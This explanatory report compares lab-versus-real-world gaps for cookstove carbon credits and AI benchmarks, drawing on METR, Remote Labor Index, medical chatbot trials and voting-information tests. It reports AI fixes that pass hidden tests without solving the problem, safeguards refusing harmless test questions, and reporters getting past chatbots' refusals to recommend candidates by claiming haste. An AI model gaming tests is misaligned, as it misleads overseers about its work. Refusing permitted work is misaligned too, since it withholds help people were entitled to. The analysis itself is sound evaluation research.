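In *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* (2024), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accuses Kenneth Newcombe, the founder and former chief executive, and Tridip Goswami, the former head of carbon accounting. No court has yet tested the allegations at trial. Prosecutors allege that surveys in Malawi and Zambia in 2021 showed only about half the expected reduction in emissions, that Newcombe called this "a disaster for us", and that the executives agreed to change the data and have an outsider fill in false survey forms. Prosecutors also allege that staff rebuilt missing or broken stoves in the survey samples and then reported them as working.

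The CFTC's civil complaint, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Kenneth Newcombe* (2024), alleges that Newcombe set a target number of credits per household for one project and that staff altered survey data to reach it. Newcombe has denied wrongdoing and, according to Carbon Pulse's *Former CQC boss Newcombe denies wrongdoing allegations* (2024), called the accusations part of a plot by a major investor to seize the company. Jason Steele, the former chief operating officer, has pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges. Prosecutors chose not to charge the company, which had itself reported the misconduct.

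A judge delayed the trial in December 2024 because Newcombe was having cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). In August 2025 the judge refused a government request to speed up the case (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025). The next conference was moved to 2026, again because of Newcombe's health (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health*, 2025). The Climate Litigation Database entry for *United States v. Newcombe* lists no trial or verdict. C-Quest filed for liquidation in February 2025 (Archer, *Carbon Project Investor C-Quest Hits Ch. 7*, 2025).

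Verra, the nonprofit that issued the credits, reviewed 22 of the projects and cancelled 5,004,915 credits. Four more projects were still under review at the time. Two projects in Malawi accounted for two-thirds of the cancellations, and each lost nearly half its credits. Some others lost only about 1%.

Verra had issued about 15.8 million credits to these 22 projects, roughly 1.5 times the number it now considers correct. The excess was much smaller than the ninefold excess in Gill-Wiehl's sample. However, the projects differ, and Verra measured the excess against its own rules, while Gill-Wiehl and colleagues used independent research. Still, the figures suggest that the freedom the rules allowed may have produced more excess credits than falsification did. The credits that remain after Verra's review satisfy the rules, but they may not each represent a tonne of carbon dioxide.

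### Crediting in 2026

Crediting programmes have tightened some of their rules. Since 2017, Gold Standard has capped the share of stoves that developers can count as in use, depending on how rigorous their survey is, and in 2021 it added the metered method. The CDM's old default values for non-renewable wood have expired, and developers can now use a cautious default of 30%. But when Gill-Wiehl and colleagues examined the rules, developers could instead calculate their own figure with a CDM tool that tends to give higher values, and few chose the default.

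Carbon credits remain an important source of money for stoves. ABC News' *Carbon credit financing emerges as Africa's biggest bet for expanding clean cooking* (2026) reports that they are making cleaner stoves affordable for millions of low-income households. But doubts about existing credits continue. I am Renew's *Korean Utilities Have 6.4 Million Tonnes of Risky Cookstove Credits* (2026) reports that South Korean power companies hold 6.4 million stove credits, bought to help meet domestic emissions targets. A UN body has marked down one of the projects by about 40%, and a European watchdog puts the true figure far lower.

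### What people gamed

People mainly gamed the surveys, default values and records around the stove. Developers chose high values for the share of wood that was non-renewable, and C-Quest staff altered answers about fuel use and left broken stoves out of the count. C-Quest staff also altered an efficiency result, which did concern the stove itself, but they changed only the reported number. None of these cases involved a stove designed to burn well in a laboratory and badly in a home.

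The laboratory efficiency figure was probably less convenient to inflate than reported stove use. Another laboratory can repeat an efficiency test on the same model, but a verifier can hardly find out months later whether a family was cooking on its new stove. Efficiency also affects only one term in the formula, and some rules don't use it at all. AI developers can likewise choose favourable settings and report selected results.

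Honest records would not have closed the whole gap, however, as the trial in Karnataka suggests.

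## How much of an AI benchmark score survives in real work?

AI researchers, unlike stove researchers, can take the exact piece of work that passed a test and show it to someone who would have to use it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with AI-written software fixes in March 2026. Even after allowing for strict reviewers, it found that roughly half of the fixes that had passed the benchmark were not good enough to use. Those fixes came from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models do far better on other tests of real work. Some benchmarks also give scores that are too low, which can be more dangerous than scores that are too high.

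### A bug, a fix and hidden tests

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A user reports a fault, somebody writes a fix, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the software. Every problem has already been through this process, so each has a human fix.

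One problem comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its username check accepted names that ended in an invisible line break. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to change the code so that the fault disappears. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, a program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees:

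- Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. For the Django problem, such a test could enter a username with a line break at the end and check that the software refuses it.
- Other tests passed before the change and should still pass. They check that the fix has not damaged anything else.

A fix counts as correct only if every test passes. Nobody has to read the code, so the benchmark is quick to run, but it leaves out much of what a maintainer would look at.

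### Showing the fixes to maintainers

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and pytest, a software-testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes to 95 of the benchmark's problems. The fixes came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. The main analysis covers the 265 fixes that had passed the tests. METR used the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests were rejecting good fixes.

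The maintainers reviewed the fixes on GitHub, the website where they normally review code. METR did not tell them who or what had written each fix, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They decided whether to accept each fix or ask for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready.

In the stove studies, the fuel, the cook and the meal often all changed between the laboratory and the home. Here the model, the problem and the fix stayed the same, and only the grader changed. Contamination, meaning test answers in a model's training data, is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, because a human fix that the model had memorized should pass a maintainer's review as well as a test.

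### Allowing for strict reviewers

Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, and some might turn down almost anything. To measure this, METR gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years ago or more recently. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR took that as the standard a model should have to match:

adjusted rate = share of problems with an acceptable AI fix ÷ 0.68

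If the maintainers would accept a model's fixes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Fixes that failed the tests count as unacceptable.

On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Taken together, the two gaps imply the following averages for every 100 problems:

- The model's fix passed the tests in about 58.
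- The maintainers would have accepted it in about 23.
- After the adjustment, that figure rises to about 33.

By this calculation, maintainers would reject about three in five of the fixes that passed, or a little over two in five after the adjustment.

The adjustment depends on only 47 human fixes, so the 68% is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The gap would still be substantial, at about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%.

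METR's set-up also differed from normal reviewing in ways that could skew the results in either direction. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the 68% and make the models look worse. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook the lack of new tests, which they would normally expect from a contributor, and they had to work without the automatic checks that usually run on a proposed change. Their strictness seems to have concerned details more than serious faults, since they judged the human fixes to be about 90% of the way to being ready on average.

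The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest fixes, so we can't tell from the study whether the project's standards or the reviewer's own were unusually strict.

These gaps can't be compared with the stove results to judge whether AI scores hold up better or worse than stove tiers. A drop of 24 percentage points means 24 more failures in every 100 problems, and a pass rate can't exceed 100%. A fourfold rise in particles per kilogram of wood is a change in emissions rather than in the number of failures, and emissions have no such limit.

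### Why maintainers turned down fixes that passed

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some fixes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which makes the code harder for others to maintain. Others solved the reported problem but broke something else. In the most serious cases, the fix did not properly solve the problem, even though it passed every hidden test. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, stresses that many of the rejections were for faults of this kind, not for style.

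A fix can pass and still be wrong because the tests cover only some of the ways people will use the software. The stove efficiency formula has a similar weakness because it counts steam toward efficiency.

The reasons also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its fixes passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

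That weakness may have changed the ranking. METR estimated the length of problem that the model had a 50% chance of solving, measured by how long a person would take to solve it.

| Model | Judged by the tests (minutes) | Judged by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |

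Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads in both columns, but GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's problems take people a similar amount of time. Differences of a few minutes in the last column may mean nothing. Still, the pattern resembles the one for stoves, where broad types kept their order in people's homes but individual products were harder to rank.

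METR concludes that a model that scores 60% on the benchmark should not be expected to resolve 60% of real software issues by itself. It does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable fixes. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR also thinks that better instructions would probably solve many of the quality problems.

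The results also can't show whether the gap will grow or shrink. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a very wide margin of error, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Paid projects judged against a professional's work

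The problems in METR's sample were small. The human fix changed about 17 lines of code on average. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on whole jobs instead. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers who agreed to sell examples of past work, and include architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

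The AI receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The score is the percentage of projects they accept.

In October 2025, Manus scored highest of six AI systems, with 2.5%, or about six projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One video was eight seconds long when the client had asked for eight minutes. Some drawings of a house showed a different building from each angle. The successes included logos, sound effects, written reports and interactive charts.

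The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, but when almost every project fails, people can agree often without being good at recognising the few successes. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by checking every deliverable that evaluators had accepted.

The scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than a year after the index appeared, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The conclusion that AI could do almost no freelance work to a professional standard was right for the models of late 2025, but it was badly wrong 13 months later.

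The 24-point gap METR found for the models of 2025 may be out of date before an organisation has finished acting on it. The newest model in its study scored 2.1% on the Remote Labor Index, about a twentieth of Fable 5.2's score. A measurement of the Philips stove in Malawi, by contrast, stays useful for as long as people can buy that stove. The reasons for METR's gap may persist even if its size changes, because a hidden test will still check only what its author thought of.

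Current models still show large differences between one kind of test and another. Anthropic's table includes OSWorld, a benchmark of operating ordinary computer programs.

| Model | OSWorld 2.1 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 20.8% |

The two benchmarks set different tasks, so the difference between the columns is not a loss in the way METR's gap is. But a buyer who saw only the OSWorld scores would think Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were almost equally good, even though one completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as the other.

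One possible explanation is that one bad part can make a whole job fail. Suppose a project has eight essential parts, and success on one doesn't affect the others. A model that gets each part right 80% of the time will complete 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of such projects. At 90%, it will complete about 43%. A model can therefore score well on short tasks and still often fail long ones, and a modest improvement on short tasks can greatly raise its success rate on long ones.

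The Remote Labor Index is still a test. It leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, and the evaluators are not spending their own money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, came closer to ordinary use by giving models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. Work can earn most of the marks and still be unusable, so this figure is not the share of tasks the models completed.

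*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is one small employer applying its own standard, but it is evidence that the gap persists in models newer than those METR studied.

### An AI grader that worked until the models changed

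Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge's strictness until the judge accepted about as much work from four earlier models as people had, roughly 3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models. People accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the AI judge accepted 17.9%. For Claude Opus 4.8, people accepted 8.3% and the AI judge accepted 18.8%.

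For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it, which AI systems are still weak at doing.

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it can help compare models, but it poorly predicted how much work a client would accept. It became much less reliable when conditions changed, as did measuring carbon monoxide in place of particles in the stove studies.

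### Tests that fail correct work

A benchmark can also score a good answer as a failure. One SWE-bench Verified problem concerns a program that draws diagrams of software and was ignoring certain labels in the code. The hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A model that fixes the fault without adding a function by that name fails.

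OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so models may have had only about three percentage points left to gain.

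Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, though Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR's maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of the 27 problems they checked. OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. If OpenAI's estimate is right, METR's assumption that every failed fix was bad makes the gap look slightly too large.

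OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their review found 249 broken.

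| Fault | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the instructions don't mention | Correct work fails |
| Instructions leave out a requirement that the tests check | Correct work fails |
| Instructions point towards the wrong behaviour | Correct work fails |
| Tests check too little of what the instructions ask for | Incomplete work passes |

The engineers judged insufficient checking to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review, so a corrected score would not necessarily be higher. The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If only about 70% of its tasks were sound, those models must have passed faulty tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark, either because the tests were too lenient or because the models guessed what the tests checked for. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

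### The same model with better tools

A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and number of attempts an evaluator uses to draw out what a model can do. In the first Remote Labor Index results, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. The difference is only about two projects, so it could be chance. But when Epoch improved its software, test environment and limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly for the models it retested. METR's study used fixes from before that upgrade.

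The Center for AI Safety later gave models much more help with the freelance projects. Each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics chip if the job required one. The Center usually allowed $50 of computing per project, and $150 for Claude Fable 5. A second AI agent inspected the work as a demanding client might and sent it back for changes. The Center found that this improved the results. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects this extra help as well as better models, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

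Refusals can also lower a score. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, sometimes including harmless test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model ranked at or near the top when an older Claude model answered the blocked questions in its place, but significantly lower when testers counted refusals as wrong answers. The lower ranking is useful to a customer who would meet the same refusals, but misleading about what the model knows.

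The right amount of help to give an AI system in a test depends on how the system will be used, so a company choosing one should look for results from a set-up like its own. If its staff will type one request and use the first answer, a score that depends on a 24-hour run with a second agent checking the work will overstate how well the system will work for them.

### When the ability is dangerous

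For most purposes, a score that is too high does more harm than one that is too low, because paying for a tool that disappoints is worse than missing a good one. But when the test measures a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, a score that is too low does more harm, because a developer may release the model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI uses evaluation results in its release decisions and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

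People who want to misuse a model may also work harder than the evaluator did to elicit its capabilities. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will usually see it fail. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one success. The failed attempts hardly matter if that person can recognise one that worked.

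ISO grades stoves on the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, which for smoke is the upper end. The upper end is also the unfavourable one for a dangerous AI ability, so a cautious evaluator would want to know how high the true figure could plausibly be.

Developers can get closer to that figure by testing a model without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, but with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology on Fable. Anthropic's published cybersecurity scores are for Mythos. If Anthropic had tested only Fable, a refusal could have been mistaken for an inability, and anyone who later got around the safeguards would have had a more capable model than the score suggested.

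## What happens when ordinary people operate the AI?

In a large British trial, three AI models named a relevant illness in about 95% of medical scenarios when researchers gave them the full description. People who used the same models for the same scenarios named one in at most about a third of cases. These users decided which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe, much as a cook decides what wood to burn and when to go back to the old fire. Professional programmers seem to have gained far more from AI, particularly since late 2025, but the extra code they write has led to a much smaller increase in finished software.

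### Medical decisions with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults one or two of ten scenarios to act out. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best option for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain it. Participants' answers about conditions counted as correct if they included at least one from the doctors' list.

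The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

On their own, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group, which had no AI model. The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the AI users. At that ratio, a success rate of one third among the AI users would correspond to nearly half in the control group.

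The fall from 95% to a third may exaggerate how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so a longer list of conditions was more likely to include a correct one. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so the scoring favoured the models if their lists were longer. Both people and models had to give a single answer about the course of action, and there accuracy fell by only about 12 percentage points.

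### Where the information was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where things went wrong.

| Model | Named a relevant condition on its own | Mentioned one in conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models' success rate fell from 95% to 69% when a person described the symptoms. People's final answers had a success rate of 34.5% or less.

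People often caused the first loss by leaving things out. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The second loss happened because people had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random.

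The models also made mistakes. Two people gave GPT-4o very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, and a doctor would probably have asked the other about that.

A benchmark question supplies the patient's history, so it leaves out the doctor's work of taking it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients that shows how much the history matters. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis.

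Bean and colleagues checked whether existing tests could have predicted the participants' difficulties. They gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded with the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. The scenarios they found difficult were also not the ones that people found difficult, so adding a conversation with a simulated patient doesn't make a test realistic.

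Unlike real patients, the trial's participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each. A person in pain might describe the symptoms more carefully, or might be too frightened to. The models are also old. The paper came out in February 2026, but the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

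More recent studies have concentrated on the AI's side of the conversation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a service OpenAI launched in January 2026 that advises people how urgently to see a doctor. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tests whether newer models ask the key questions first, with and without a short added instruction. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which had no human participants, argues that some apparent failures come from the way researchers set the test. A model that asks better questions could recover much of the first loss, but only a trial with people can show whether they act on the answers.

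### Programmers who no longer want to work without AI

METR, which ran the study of AI-written fixes and project maintainers, has also measured how using AI affects the time developers take to complete tasks. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

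The result got a lot of attention, and METR (2025) worried that people would take it to mean that AI tools were not generally useful. METR had recently published research showing that AI systems could complete tasks that take people an hour or two. The trial measured only whether AI tools saved time for experts working on software they already knew well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%, so neither result by itself establishes that AI saved time.

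METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

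Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two, cutting the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 10%.

The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that AI likely speeds these developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much.

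*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, and doesn't present this figure as a best guess.

METR is now considering shorter trials with better pay, fixed tasks, and records of how developers use AI in their normal work. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would agree to take part.

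Researchers in Uganda and Malawi gave people new stoves and found that they kept cooking the old way, whereas METR had trouble persuading some developers to work without AI.

### More code, and somewhat more software

Two studies from 2026 avoid METR's recruitment problem by using records of ordinary work. They cover far more people, but nobody assigned the AI at random, so it is harder to be sure what caused the changes.

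*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the pull requests submitted per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

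AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised output by about 46%. The rest of the increase happened across the whole company at once, so the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI, for example through automated reviewers that everyone used.

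People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, since the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is reassuring about sudden failures but is weaker evidence of code quality, because a fault can go unnoticed for months and people often fix bad code instead of removing it. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed also fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% by the end. Merging therefore required less human scrutiny in 2026 than in 2024, which makes the count of merged changes a weaker measure of useful work. METR's maintainers turned down many fixes that had passed automatic tests, while this company was asking its engineers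 to review less.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work from code to release by combining public records for more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on their AI use. They measured coding activity in commits, which are saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the same developers started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, which are versions ready for people to use.

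The gap is even wider when researchers count lines of code. IT Brew reports that agents that work alongside developers increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The benefit therefore looks 37 times as large when measured by lines of code as when measured by releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the job that still depend on people. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go to writing code and the rest to deciding what to build, checking it and getting it approved. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to 13 and the release takes 77 hours, so the team can put out 30% more releases. The figure of 36 hours is invented to fit the result, but the example shows how a huge gain in one step can produce a modest gain overall. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, this team could produce only 56%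 more releases unless it also sped up the other 64 hours of work.

They also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. The new apps may still have value, since people have limited time and may replace a worse app with a better one.

AI has a rough equivalent of the steps from a stove's laboratory result to a family's health, and these studies measure different steps.

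| Study | Link it measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | From the model's advice to a person's decision | Whether real patients would get better care |
| METR | From access to AI to the time a task takes | How much the finished work is worth |
| He and colleagues | From use of AI to changes submitted and merged | Whether customers got better software |
| Demirer and colleagues | From use of AI to software releases | Whether the software helped anyone |

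The doubling of merged changes at one company doesn't contradict the 30% rise in releases, because a company can merge twice as many changes without giving its customers twice as much. None of the four studies measured the final outcome, which for stoves was health.

### Is the tested system the one people use?

Researchers often test AI models through an API, a connection that lets one program send questions to another. This is quicker than typing into a website, but a chatbot's website or app adds instructions, safeguards and tools such as web search, so the answers may differ. Stove laboratories don't have quite this problem, because they test the same stove that families buy.

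This difference was central to a dispute over voting information. Just before the US midterm elections, the American broadcaster NPR reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The story drew on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

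Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that, in an internal comparison, Claude's answers from the API and the website were similar. Outsiders have little information with which to judge that comparison.

There is better evidence, though on other kinds of question, that a model can perform differently through its API and in its chat product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions through both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average in the chat products, but some differences were much larger. In a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse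 in the chat product.

On a benchmark where scores ranged widely, from about 12% to 63%, the systems ranked in almost the same order through the API and in the chat products. On one where every system scored between 92% and 96%, the order through the API was almost no help in predicting the order in the chat products.

These results don't settle the argument about Claude. Anthropic's complaint implies that the API made its product look worse than it is, while Wang and colleagues found that APIs usually make products look better. But they switched off web search where they could and asked Gemini not to use it, and search is probably what a chatbot most needs to get a registration deadline right. They also couldn't confirm that companies run exactly the same model on the API and the website. Whether the API makes a product look better or worse, the website has to be tested separately.

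Marking rules also affect the result. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate test from September, found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Counting only the inaccurate or outdated answers reduces this to 12%, close to the figure in NPR's story, although the two tests used different questions and models.

NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. According to Bot Mutiny, reporters got past most refusals by saying the voter was in a hurry, and four chatbots supplied lists of candidates within two or three prompts. A test with one question per conversation would have recorded five refusals. OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to get a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that such requests appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations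 with Claude. If so, this failure affects few conversations, whereas a wrong deadline could mislead anyone who asks an ordinary question.

### How far the comparison with households goes

AI users closely resemble stove users in some ways. People who leave out a symptom, like cooks who use sticks that are too long for the stove, do what comes naturally, and the tool works worse than it did for an expert. The benefit also depends on how much people use the tool. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output within nine months, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. The most productive developers may have chosen to use AI most, so the differences between the groups probably overstate its effect.

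Users' opinions are also a poor guide to performance in both fields. In the medical trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend AI models for medical purposes, even though they had done no better. Most owners of the failed stove in Orissa said they would recommend it.

Stacking, where a family keeps using its open fire alongside a clean stove, adds smoke to the kitchen and spoils the clean stove's benefit. Using two sources of information, however, can make a decision safer if the person notices when they disagree and knows which to trust. For example, a patient who keeps checking the health service's website may catch a chatbot's mistake. In the medical trial, the old method was better for identifying conditions.

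People can also learn to use AI. Output at the software company rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and most of the estimated gain came with accumulated use. People in the medical trial had little chance to learn, because nobody did more than two scenarios. Practice did not always help with stoves. Families in Malawi relied on their new stoves less over time, partly because the stoves kept breaking.

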